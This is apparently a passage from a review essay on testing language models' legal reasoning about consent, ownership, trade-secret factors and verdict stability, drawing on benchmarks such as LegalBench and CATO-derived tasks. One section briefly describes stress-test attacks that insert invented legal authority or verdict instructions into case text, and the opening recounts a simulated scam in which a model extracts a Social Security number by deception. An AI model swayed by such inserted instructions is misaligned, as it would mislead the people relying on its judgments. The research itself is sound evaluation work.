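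In the basic set-up, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder of the information always shared it when the right person needed it, and never shared it when nobody needed it and the person asking had no relevant role. Mistakes were more common when the need was real but the wrong person asked. In one exchange, the model seeking the information plays a scammer who pretends to work for the immigration service. He tells a woman that he cannot review her citizenship application without her Social Security number. When she asks him to prove who he is, he replies that the portal for checking his identity also requires the number, then warns that any delay threatens her status, and she gives him the number.

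The woman agrees to hand over the number only because of a lie and a threat, so on the textbook view her consent is not valid. Ebead and colleagues count her disclosure as inappropriate because the scammer has no right to the number, and they do not ask the model whether she consented. A researcher could add that question to the end of each conversation. Someone who judges deceived consent as Sommers's participants did might answer yes, because a lie about who is asking does not change what the woman handed over. That person could still think the scammer had no right to the number.

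DelegationBench, a test of AI agents' permissions, came closer to removing consent while changing nothing else. Every model approved of an action much less often when the user had not asked for it. But the test covered instructions to an agent about the user's own affairs, and a request to move a meeting is simpler than a patient's consent to share her records.

### When the prompt changes the answer

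A model's answers about privacy can also shift when neither consent nor any other relevant fact has changed. In an earlier study, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that models' judgments of whether an information flow was appropriate changed when the researchers reworded the question or changed the positions on the answer scale. In *Position*, they examine nine papers that apply contextual integrity to models. Several averaged repeated answers to the same prompt, but none checked whether rewording the prompt or reordering the options changed the result.

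*PrivaCI-Bench* shows how much a prompt can change a model's score. When Li and colleagues told the models to plan and work through each case step by step, GPT-4o-mini's score on the same GDPR cases fell from 92% to 66% and DeepSeek R1's fell from 91% to 48%. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 85% to 90%. Formatting may explain part of the fall, because Li and colleagues marked an answer as wrong if their software could not read it. They also ran each test only once, so the results don't show whether the models would give the same answers if tested again.

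Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend asking a model the same question in several wordings and accepting only an answer that most of the wordings produce. This gives a steadier estimate of the model's usual view, but it can hide the inconsistency that a test of consent should measure. If six wordings out of ten lead a model to permit a disclosure, a majority vote records a yes and omits the four that did not. Reporting the split as well would show both the model's usual answer and how often it changes with the wording.

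They also object that the papers treat the law as if it settled what privacy requires. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. This objection matters less for a test of legal concepts, where the law determines the right answer, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

### The same lie in four fields

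Sommers asked people about similar lies in five fields. A test of consistency needs this kind of comparison, but none of the model experiments described here makes it. Arbel studied purchases, Liu and the Greek study covered sexual assault, and Li and colleagues studied privacy. Their models, questions and scales differ too much to show whether any one model treats consent obtained by deception the same way in purchases, medical care, sex and app use.

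Most of the material would come from Sommers's scenarios. For data protection, a researcher could add a case in which someone agrees to share their location with an app only because the company falsely promises not to sell the data. The legal answers should not all be the same, as this simplified comparison shows.

| Field | What valid consent does | Usual effect of a lie about a deal breaker |
|---|---|---|
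| Contract | Creates duties for both sides | The deceived person can cancel |
| Surgery | Ends the surgeon's duty not to operate | Defeats consent, on the textbook view |
| Sex | Ends the other person's duty not to touch | Leaves consent standing in many American states, unless the lie is about the act itself |
| Data protection, under the GDPR | Provides a legal basis for a particular use of data | Defeats consent, which has to be informed |

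Questions about contract need different wording from questions about the other three. In Hohfeld's terms, the buyers of the house with termites use a power to take on new duties, such as paying the price, whereas a patient uses a power to release the surgeon from a duty. Asking whether consent made the act permissible suits the operation but hardly fits the sale, where it is more useful to ask whether the buyers still have to pay.

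Because the rules differ between fields, the test should state each field's rule in the prompt and ask, in separate conversations, whether the person consented and whether the act was permitted. Suppose the prompt says that any deliberate lie about cost defeats consent to surgery. A model that applies this rule should answer that Sophia did not consent to the bunion operation and that the surgeon had no permission to perform it. If it gives only the first answer, it has applied the rule to consent but not to the permission that depends on it.

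The versions should also include an honest yes, a plain refusal, a threat and a lie about what the operation is. Without the refusal, the researcher could not tell whether the model treats a lie as weakening consent or removing it. Sommers's participants drew this distinction, rating Sophia's consent at 42 after the lie and 8 after she had said no.

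## Intermediate concepts in trade-secret cases

To test how models apply consent, a researcher would first have to write out the rules that connect facts to consent. Kevin Ashley and his colleagues have already written such rules for American trade-secret law. They listed the facts that matter in these disputes, the more abstract considerations those facts support, and the legal issues those considerations bear on. A computer can apply these rules, so researchers can score exactly how well a language model uses the intermediate considerations.

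Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a business keeps secret, such as a manufacturing process. The business (the plaintiff) can sue someone (the defendant) who obtained the information by improper means such as deception, or who used it knowing it was confidential. Defendants often argue that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.

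### From facts to factors

In the 1980s, Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that compares a new trade-secret dispute with decided cases. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland 1987) explains that HYPO does this using *dimensions*. A typical dimension, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret, is a scale that runs from facts favouring one side to facts favouring the other.

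Vincent Aleven and Ashley later built CATO, which teaches law students to argue from past cases. It replaces the scales with 26 *factors*, 13 for each side. Each factor is a typical fact pattern that is either present in a case or not. For example, one factor helps the plaintiff if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, and another helps the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures. Some factors are similar, such as one that applies if someone *could* learn the information by taking the product apart and another that applies if the defendant did so.

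*Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) shows how lawyers could use these factors to argue about a dispute called *Motorola*. Three factors favour the plaintiff: it had security measures, it had a nondisclosure agreement, and the defendant had tried to lure away its employees with a bribe. Four favour the defendant: the agreement did not specify what was secret, the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors knew it, and the defendant had developed its own independently.

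The plaintiff in *Motorola* can cite *Aries*, an earlier case in which the plaintiff won and which also involved security measures and a nondisclosure agreement. The defendant can reply that *Aries* had none of the four factors that help the defendant in *Motorola*, and that the products in *Aries* were identical. The defendant can also cite *Eaton*, in which the defendant won. *Eaton* has everything in common with *Motorola* that *Aries* does, plus three of the four factors that help the defendant.

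Aleven and Ashley acknowledge that this is a simplification. Lawyers don't work from a fixed list of factors, and legal questions often have no provably correct answer. Even so, CATO produced respectable arguments. In a study with 17 first-semester law students, the program scored 78% on the argument questions in the final test, while the two groups of students averaged 41% and 46%.

### Concerns and issues

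The 1995 model did not represent why a factor matters. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) added this through a hierarchy above the factors. The version that researchers have since used to test language models has 11 *concerns*, which are abstract legal considerations, and five *issues*, which are the main questions in a trade-secret claim. The table shows three routes through the hierarchy.

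| Factor | Helps | Concern | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Did the defendant have notice of confidentiality? | Was there a confidential relationship? |
| The plaintiff took no security measures | Defendant | Did the plaintiff make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret? | Was the information a trade secret? |
| The defendant used invasive techniques to get the information | Plaintiff | Did the defendant use questionable means? | Did the defendant obtain the information improperly? |

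Concerns are mediating concepts, but they are less strictly tied to facts than ownership is in Ross's diagram. Under Ross's rules, someone who lawfully buys a bicycle owns it. By contrast, a company's use of locks and passwords is only some evidence that it made reasonable efforts to protect its secrets, and other facts may outweigh that evidence.

Ownership is one of the five issues in the hierarchy. A defendant who owns the information cannot be liable for misappropriating it. One factor favors a defendant who was the sole developer of the plaintiff's product while employed by the plaintiff, because a person arguably should have property rights in their own invention.

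### Comparing two cases

Li Zhang, Matthias Grabmair, Morgan Gray and Ashley turned CATO's method into three tasks for language models in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, a paper presented at a conference in March 2026. Each task compares a current case with a precedent, an earlier case whose winner is known.

- *Finding distinctions.* A distinction is a factor that is present in only one of the cases and makes the current case weaker for the side that won the precedent.
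- *Judging one distinction.* A lawyer can *emphasise* a distinction if it supports a concern or issue for which the same side has no support in the other case. A lawyer can *downplay* it if the other case contains a substitute, meaning a different factor that supports the same concern or issue for the same side.
- *Listing the significant distinctions.* A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

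A factor may support several concerns and issues, so a lawyer may be able to emphasise a distinction on one of them while the opponent downplays it on another. The distinction is significant only if it has no substitute on any of them.

Each link in the hierarchy is either strong or weak, and a route from a factor to a concern is strong only if every link along it is strong. A weak route is *blocked* if the same case contains a factor that favors the opposing side and has a strong route to the same concern. A factor's support is *effective* if its route is strong, or weak but not blocked.

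In an example used to illustrate the tasks, a company sues a former employee. The employee knew the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had signed an agreement waiving confidentiality. In the precedent, another company lost a similar case because it had no security measures.

Both cases lack security measures, so that factor does not distinguish them. Only the current case has a waiver, but the waiver helps the defendant, who won the precedent, so it gives no reason to depart from the earlier result. The only distinction is the employee's knowledge. It supports the concern about notice of confidentiality, for which the plaintiff in the precedent had no support. The company's lawyer can therefore emphasise this distinction, the employee's lawyer cannot downplay it, and it is significant.

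Adding facts to the precedent can change this answer. Suppose the employee's knowledge strongly supports notice of confidentiality, a signed nondisclosure agreement weakly supports it, and a waiver counts strongly against it. Suppose also that notice is strongly linked to a confidential relationship and that no other links matter.

| Facts of the precedent | Is there a substitute for the employee's knowledge? | Is the distinction significant? |
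|---|---|---|
| No security measures | No | Yes |
| No security measures, nondisclosure agreement | Yes, the agreement | No |
| No security measures, nondisclosure agreement, waiver | No, because the waiver blocks the agreement | Yes |

The employee's knowledge is the only difference in all three versions. A model that only compares the two lists of factors would find this difference each time but could not tell when it matters.

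### How the models did

The researchers wrote one program to generate pairs of cases, with four factors in each case, and another to work out the right answers by applying the rules. They gave each model 253 pairs per task. The models received lists of factors rather than stories, along with definitions, step-by-step instructions and a worked example. For the two tasks that needed the hierarchy, they also received a text diagram of it. When a task asked for a list, a single missing or extra factor made the answer wrong.

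| Model | Finding distinctions | Judging one distinction | Listing the significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 100% | 30% | 0% |

All the models could compare two lists of factors. They did worse when they had to follow the factors up through the hierarchy, and much worse when they had to do so for every distinction in a pair of cases.

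The researchers examined one pair of cases that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong. Only the current case involved identical products, which suggest that the defendant used the plaintiff's information and, at a higher level of the hierarchy, that the defendant obtained it improperly. The precedent involved invasive techniques, which also support a finding of improper means. Under the rules, this factor substitutes for the identical products, so they are not a significant distinction. GPT-OSS-120B overlooked the link from invasive techniques to improper means, which runs through the concern about questionable means, and called the identical products significant.

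### How much of the drop is due to the scoring

Under exact matching, one misjudged distinction makes the whole answer wrong. The pair of cases that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong had four distinctions. A model that judges each distinction correctly 79% of the time, as the thinking version of Qwen3 did when given them one at a time, would get all four right about 39% of the time (0.79⁴). Qwen3 actually scored 34%, so the strict scoring could account for nearly all of its drop.

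It can't explain GPT-5's score of 23%. At 92% accuracy per distinction, GPT-5 should have listed four correctly about 72% of the time. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even then the expected score would be 52%, more than twice the actual one. This assumes that errors are independent and that the distinctions were equally hard in both tasks. The second assumption may be wrong, because the researchers tailored the cases to each task. Publishing how many distinctions the models misjudged in each list would resolve much of this uncertainty.

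The scores for judging one distinction are also in some doubt. According to the paper, a model had to be right both about whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and about whether the opponent could downplay it. But the prompt in the appendix contains only a yes-or-no question about whether the distinction is significant. If the researchers scored the task that way, a model could get about half the answers right by guessing, assuming both answers were equally common, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% would be a weak result.

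### What the models had to know

The prompts supplied all the rules, so the models did not need to know any trade-secret law. A researcher could replace every label in the diagram with a made-up word like "tû-tû" and the correct answers would stay the same. The tasks therefore fit Ross's view of legal concepts, that using a concept well means following the rules for when it applies and what follows from it.

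The researchers see an advantage in using artificial cases, which make it harder for a model to adapt a solution it has seen before. With an ordinary legal story, a model may appear to reason well by adapting one, which would hide any difficulty with the hierarchy. Running the same tasks with made-up labels would show whether the models also relied on what they already knew about trade secrets.

But a model that follows the diagram perfectly might still misread a real dispute, because it would first have to recognise which factors are present. The tasks don't test this step, although *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) found that information about all 26 factors can be read from the internal activations of three small models. The tasks test whether a model can trace facts to concerns and issues, but not whether it can work out the consequences, such as whether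 a court should order the defendant to stop using the information.

Real disputes can also have more than four factors, as *Motorola* does. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) tested models on invented credit-card applications and found that the models could reason from past cases when there were few factors but struggled as the number grew. Combining them with a symbolic reasoning program helped only in cases with many factors.

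All six models in the trade-secret study date from 2025, and as of December 2026 apparently no one has published a rerun on newer ones. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that can write and run code might avoid the difficulty by writing a program to apply the rules, as the researchers did.

### Longer reasoning on wrong answers

The study takes its title from a comparison of how much the models reasoned before answering, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on answers it got wrong and 3,081 on those it got right. When listing the significant distinctions, it averaged 7,355 tokens on wrong answers and 6,126 on right ones.

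This pattern was not consistent across models, although the researchers describe it that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on right answers than on wrong ones in both tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was less than 0.2% when listing the significant distinctions.

Harder cases probably take more reasoning and also produce more errors, so the pattern, where it does hold, doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. A researcher could test whether it does by giving a model the same cases with different limits on how much it may reason.

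The two versions of Qwen3 come closest to such a comparison. The one trained to reason at length scored 49 percentage points higher when judging one distinction and 34 points higher when listing the significant ones. But length alone does not ensure a high score. The reasoning version of Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both used more than 15,000 tokens per answer on the listing task, yet Qwen3 had the best score and Flash had the worst of the models that reasoned before answering.

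The benefit of thinking also depends on the task. *BenGER* (2026), which tests whether models can apply German legal rules to facts, compared the same two versions of Qwen3. The thinking version scored only 3.5 points higher on one set of questions and 4.1 on another, possibly because a model can reason in its answer when it writes out a legal solution, whereas the trade-secret tasks require little more than a list or a yes or no.

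### When only the answer counts

Most legal benchmarks have no hierarchy like CATO's for checking a model's reasoning, and many score only the final answer. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks from many fields and concluded that too few evaluate whether the process behind an answer is credible.

A correct answer may reveal little about a model's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights in three set-ups. Always answering that the state had violated the applicant's rights would have been right 77% of the time. Two set-ups matched that accuracy and the third got one more case right, but the quality of the models' reasoning differed markedly between the set-ups.

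*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known collection of legal tests, uses both kinds of scoring. It contains 162 tasks of six types, assembled with the help of legal professionals.

| Type | Number of tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Recognise the legal questions that a situation raises |
| Rule-recall | 5 | State a legal rule or answer a question about it |
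| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Give the outcome when a rule applies to some facts |
| Rule-application | The same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome |
| Interpretation | 118 | Find or classify something in a legal text |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identify what a piece of legal argument does |

The same 12 tasks therefore produce separate scores for the answer and the explanation. One question tests the rule that American federal courts can hear some disputes only if the claim is for more than $75,000 and the parties are "diverse", meaning they come from different states. In the question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court could not hear the case and noted that the sum was too small. But it also said the two were not diverse *because* they came from different states, which is backwards. With a claim for $80,000,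 the same mistake would have led to the wrong answer.

A law-trained reader graded the explanations. GPT-3.5 scored 78% for its answers, but only 59% of its explanations were free of errors and 44% contained the necessary reasoning. For GPT-4, the figures were 90%, 82% and 80%. The answer and explanation scores are not strictly comparable, because Guha and colleagues calculated them differently and graded only a sample of the explanations for some tasks.

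### Ownership and consent in LegalBench

None of the 12 tasks on applying rules is about ownership or consent. Half concern diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear certain disputes between parties from different states. The others cover hearsay, the distinctiveness of trademarks, a court's power over a defendant, telemarketing, which body of law governs a contract, and whether a company that buys another's assets also takes on its liabilities.

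Ownership and consent appear mainly in the interpretation tasks, where the model has to recognise a type of contract clause. These four are the most relevant:

- Does intellectual property that one party creates become the other party's property?
- Do the parties share ownership of intellectual property?
- Does a party have to consent, or receive notice, before the other transfers the contract to someone else?
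- Can one party end the contract if the other is taken over, or does the takeover require its consent or notice to it?

These tasks test whether a model can spot a legal concept rather than apply it. In the example for the contract-transfer question, the clause forbids a transfer "without the prior written consent of the other party". A model can answer correctly by recognising that phrase, without deciding whether an email saying "fine by me" would count as written consent or whether a transfer made without consent would have any effect.

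The question about whether one party's intellectual property becomes the other's requires a little more of the model. In the example, a university promises to assign something to a company on request, and the model has to recognise that assignment transfers ownership. This tests only one ground of ownership, a contract term, and the model doesn't have to say what the new owner may do.

One of the rule-recall tasks also tests the grounds of a mediating concept, with questions about what different countries require for citizenship, but it has no questions about what citizens are entitled to. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench tests each legal skill separately, whereas lawyers have to use them together on the same facts.

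### Scores in late 2026

The highest scores on LegalBench are close together. On 13 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-5 scored 86.02%, only about two and a half points below the leader, although it had correctly listed the significant distinctions in fewer than a quarter of the trade-secret cases.

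An overall score could also hide a complete failure on ownership. If all 162 tasks count equally, a model that got every question wrong in the two tasks on intellectual property ownership would lose at most 1.2 points.

Models score much lower when they have to complete whole pieces of legal work. Gemini 4 Argon also led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests agents on legal work with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but it passed 27.08% of the tasks on 30 October. That work requires many skills besides legal reasoning, so the low score is not evidence that the model misapplies legal concepts.

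A researcher could extend LegalBench's ownership questions to test whether a model links the grounds for ownership to its consequences. Suppose a contract provides that the software a developer writes will become the client's property once the client pays. A LegalBench question would be whether the clause transfers ownership. The researcher would also ask, in separate conversations, who may license the software to another company before the payment and who may do so afterwards. The researcher would then ask the same questions about a client that bought all the rights to finished software, and check whether the model gives both clients the same rights once they own the software.

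## Changes that should and should not alter a verdict

Comparing a model's answers about the two clients' rights is informative only if the model would give the same answers again. Testing for repeat stability therefore comes before testing whether irrelevant changes leave the verdict the same and relevant ones alter it.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same hard legal question repeatedly. They took 500 U.S. federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the originals were almost certainly in the models' training data. The task was to choose which of the two parties should win.

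Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models from 2024 every question 20 times at temperature 0. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. They also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which runs only at temperature 1, and it was unstable on 14 of them.

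Temperature 0 should make a model's answers repeatable, but companies run their models on many servers, and small differences in how those servers round and add numbers may change a close decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not check this explanation because the models are proprietary.

Their measure shows whether a model ever changes its answer, not how often a user would notice. If a model gives the winner it names less often in 5% of runs, there is a 64% chance of seeing that answer at least once in 20 runs. More runs would therefore have raised all the percentages.

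A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. This is less troubling than a mistake, since the judges had disagreed about these cases too. But courts are not supposed to leave results to chance, and Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

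Later measurements are more reassuring, but they use easier questions. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) tested models on questions for patent attorneys. At a temperature of 0.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B gave their most common answer almost 100% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result for Claude, because if it gave a different answer one time in 20 on 10.6% of the questions, it would still give its most common answer 99.5% of the time overall.

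Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute about a car accident, 25 times each. For each version, it gave the same answer all 25 times, even at temperature 1. The experiment's designers thought the dispute had a legally correct answer, whereas the appeals had divided experienced judges. Asking a current model the 500 questions would show whether newer models are also consistent on hard cases.

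### Steady on each wording, divided between them

Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers more stable across repeats without making the model less sensitive to wording. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" under one wording of a question and equally towards "no" under another. At temperature 1, it might answer "yes" 73% of the time to the first and 27% to the second. At temperature 0.25, those figures would become 98% and 2%. The model would then almost always give the same answer to the same wording, but switching to the other wording would almost always reverse it.

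*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses a similar calculation to explain results from a Qwen model and a Gemma model. At lower temperatures, both became more consistent across repeats and more dependent on the prompt. The models were grading answers, not deciding legal cases, but the arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict.

The effect of wording on a model's answers matters in court because some American judges have started asking models what words mean. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the dispute was over whether his insurance for landscaping work covered a child's injury.

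Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested GPT-4 and 14 downloadable models on 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 Americans had already judged. The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. One version asked whether the contractor was covered, "yes or no", and another ended with "no or yes". Others asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right.

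Slight changes in format sometimes led the models to completely different conclusions. Their judgments were at best moderately correlated with people's, and only for some models and formats. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, had already tested models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios and found that they were sensitive to wording.

Some of the nine formats are harder than others. To say whether it disagrees that the contractor is *not* covered, a model has to work through a double negative, so a wrong answer may not reflect how it understands "landscaping". Swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" is a cleaner test of whether wording alone changes the verdict. Purushothama and colleagues also took each verdict from the probabilities of the model's first word, so the models could not reason before answering. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models that people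 use in late 2026.

### Theft or fraud

A model that never changed its verdict would pass all these tests. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, therefore combine two kinds of edits to criminal cases. *Should-not-change* edits change the defendant's gender or wealth, paraphrase the facts, or add an irrelevant expert opinion. *Should-change* edits alter a legally relevant fact, such as the defendant's intent, the amount taken or whether they acted in self-defence. Some should-change edits move a case across the boundary between similar offences, such as theft and fraud.

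The boundary between theft and fraud often depends on whether the victim gave up the property willingly. Suppose Lin leaves a watch in a café and a stranger takes it. The table shows how three edits to this case would usually affect the offence in a legal system that draws this distinction.

| Edit to the story | Offence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger is a wealthy surgeon | Theft | No |
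| The stranger pretends that the manufacturer is recalling the watch, and Lin gives it to him for good | Fraud | Yes |
| The stranger asks to look at the watch, Lin passes it to him, and he runs away with it | Theft | No |

In the last version, Lin hands over the watch but agrees only to let the stranger look at it. A model that associates any handover with fraud would get this version wrong.

The recall story also shows that the same consent can count for one purpose and not for another. Lin's agreement makes the offence fraud rather than theft, but it doesn't entitle the stranger to keep the watch. Legal systems draw the line between fraud and theft differently. English courts, for example, can convict someone of theft even if the owner handed the thing over because of a lie.

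### How to score a change

Chen and colleagues write x for the original case, τ(x) for the edited case and f for the model, so f(x) is the model's verdict on the original. They define two scores:

Invariance = share of should-not-change pairs in which f(τ(x)) = f(x)

Change alignment = share of should-change pairs in which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

The second formula counts any change, even to a wrong answer. Here is how it would score four models on the original watch story and the recall story.

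| Verdict on the original | Verdict on the recall story | Change alignment | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Fraud | 1 | Both |
| Theft | Robbery | 1 | First only |
| Fraud | Theft | 1 | Neither |
| Fraud | Fraud | 0 | Second only |

A model that gets both stories backwards receives full marks. Invariance has a similar weakness, because a model can repeat the same wrong verdict.

An appendix to the paper defines change alignment differently, as an average score on the should-change cases, so it is unclear which definition produced the published figures. Chen and colleagues also report *statute correctness*, which requires the model to list exactly the right articles of the criminal code after the edit. This measure is closer to what a lawyer would mean by sensitivity, but it does not check whether the model's first answer was right.

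### GPT-5.2 and LexGuard

To test changes that should alter a verdict, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law. One pair starts with a bribery case, then adds an intermediary, a benefit and the defendant's surrender to the police. The surrender brings in Article 67, which can reduce the punishment. Because the story changes in three ways at once, a correct answer does not show which change affected the model's answer.

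Researchers compared GPT-5.2 with *LexGuard*, a system that uses GPT-5.2 to read cases and a separate program to apply the law. They first turned each article of the legal code into formal conditions. One copy of the model then reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each proposes facts and articles. A *solver*, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, rejects any article whose conditions the facts do not meet.

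| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change alignment | 74.3% | 73.6% | 83.5% |
| Exactly the right articles after a should-change edit | 69.1% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Same articles after a should-not-change attack | 5.7% | 7.4% | 26.0% |
| Exactly the right articles from a group of similar ones | 58.6% | 62.5% | 88.7% |

LexGuard did best on all four measures. On the second measure, adding worked examples to GPT-5.2's prompt closed more than half of its gap with LexGuard. When GPT-5.2 failed on groups of similar articles, it usually left out an article that applied (39.4% of cases) rather than choosing a wrong one from the group (6.4%), so confusing one offence with another explains only a small part of its errors.

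The invariance scores need the most caution. They cover only attacks, in which someone adds text such as an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict, and not paraphrases or changes to the defendant's gender. Each verdict is a list of articles of law, so adding or dropping one article counts as a change. Asking GPT-5.2 about the same case twice without an attack would show how much its lists vary on their own.

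The published rates also imply that GPT-5.2 listed exactly the right articles in only about 2% of these cases before any attack. Its 5.7% therefore mostly measures whether it repeated a wrong or incomplete list.

LexGuard uses a solver instead of the language model to derive legal consequences from the facts. The solver applies the same conditions every time, and the defendant's gender or wealth cannot affect those conditions. But the model still has to find the facts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its errors can affect the result.

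Their own worked example, about a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine, contains such an error. The case description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no criminal conviction. Both copies of the model listed previous convictions, and the solver, reasoning correctly from this false premise, applied the article that increases the punishment for repeat offenders.

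### Precedent and sympathy

People also respond to details that should not matter. In 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 U.S. federal judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant was a military leader who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically towards the crimes.

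Some judges read a precedent that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, while others read one that did require it, which supported reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the court.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, running each version 25 times. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the judges and law students from a later experiment upheld the conviction. The percentages are derived from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

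| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The defendant's character did not significantly affect GPT-4o's decisions, whereas the judges upheld the conviction significantly more often when he was unsympathetic. The judges' percentages are rough because only about eight judges considered each version. A judge might also see remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent, which would make it legally relevant.

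Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, but precedent changed its decisions only modestly. It upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported them and still upheld 76% when precedent supported reversal. The students' rate fell further, from about 92% to 60%. These results suggest that GPT-4o leans towards upholding the lower court, but they do not prove that it made a mistake, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding.

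GPT-4o's behaviour also depended on its instructions. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, it still treated the two defendants alike, but precedent no longer made a significant difference. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, precedent and the defendant's character both mattered more than before, and GPT-4o agreed with the conviction *more* often if the defendant was sympathetic.

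Newer models gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy at both temperatures tested, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both precedent and sympathy. GPT-4.1 favoured the sympathetic defendant at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.7. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it received summaries of the longest documents. But those cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so a difference between the models seems a more likely explanation.

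### A rule, a standard and a limit on damages

The car accident in *Silicon Formalism* comes from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges. A passenger is seriously injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the experiment presents it, limits her recovery for these losses to $250,000, while Nebraska law sets no limit. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

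Three things vary. The first is whether the judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a *rule* that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser *standard*, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both friends lived. The second is whether the accident happens in Kansas and the friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round. The third is whether the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic character.

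The court's location and the facts about the accident should change the answer, but sympathy should not. Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Human judges gave it 52% of the time, although sympathy did not sway them either. The judges seem to have disliked Kansas's limit on damages, since they applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, while it was the expected answer in 46%.

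Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 92% and GPT-4o with 90%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule, so it always chose the law of the friends' home state. Its verdicts were stable, unaffected by sympathy and responsive to the facts, but they did not change when the law did.

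GPT-5's perfect score depends on the designers' reading of South Dakota law. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard always points to the shared home state, because judges may weigh other connections, such as where the accident happened. Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of that discretion, and GPT-5 may have treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

The experiment tests what follows from where people live. A fuller test would also vary the facts that make a place someone's home, for example by making one of the friends a student who spends half the year in another state.

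### Whether variability rules models out

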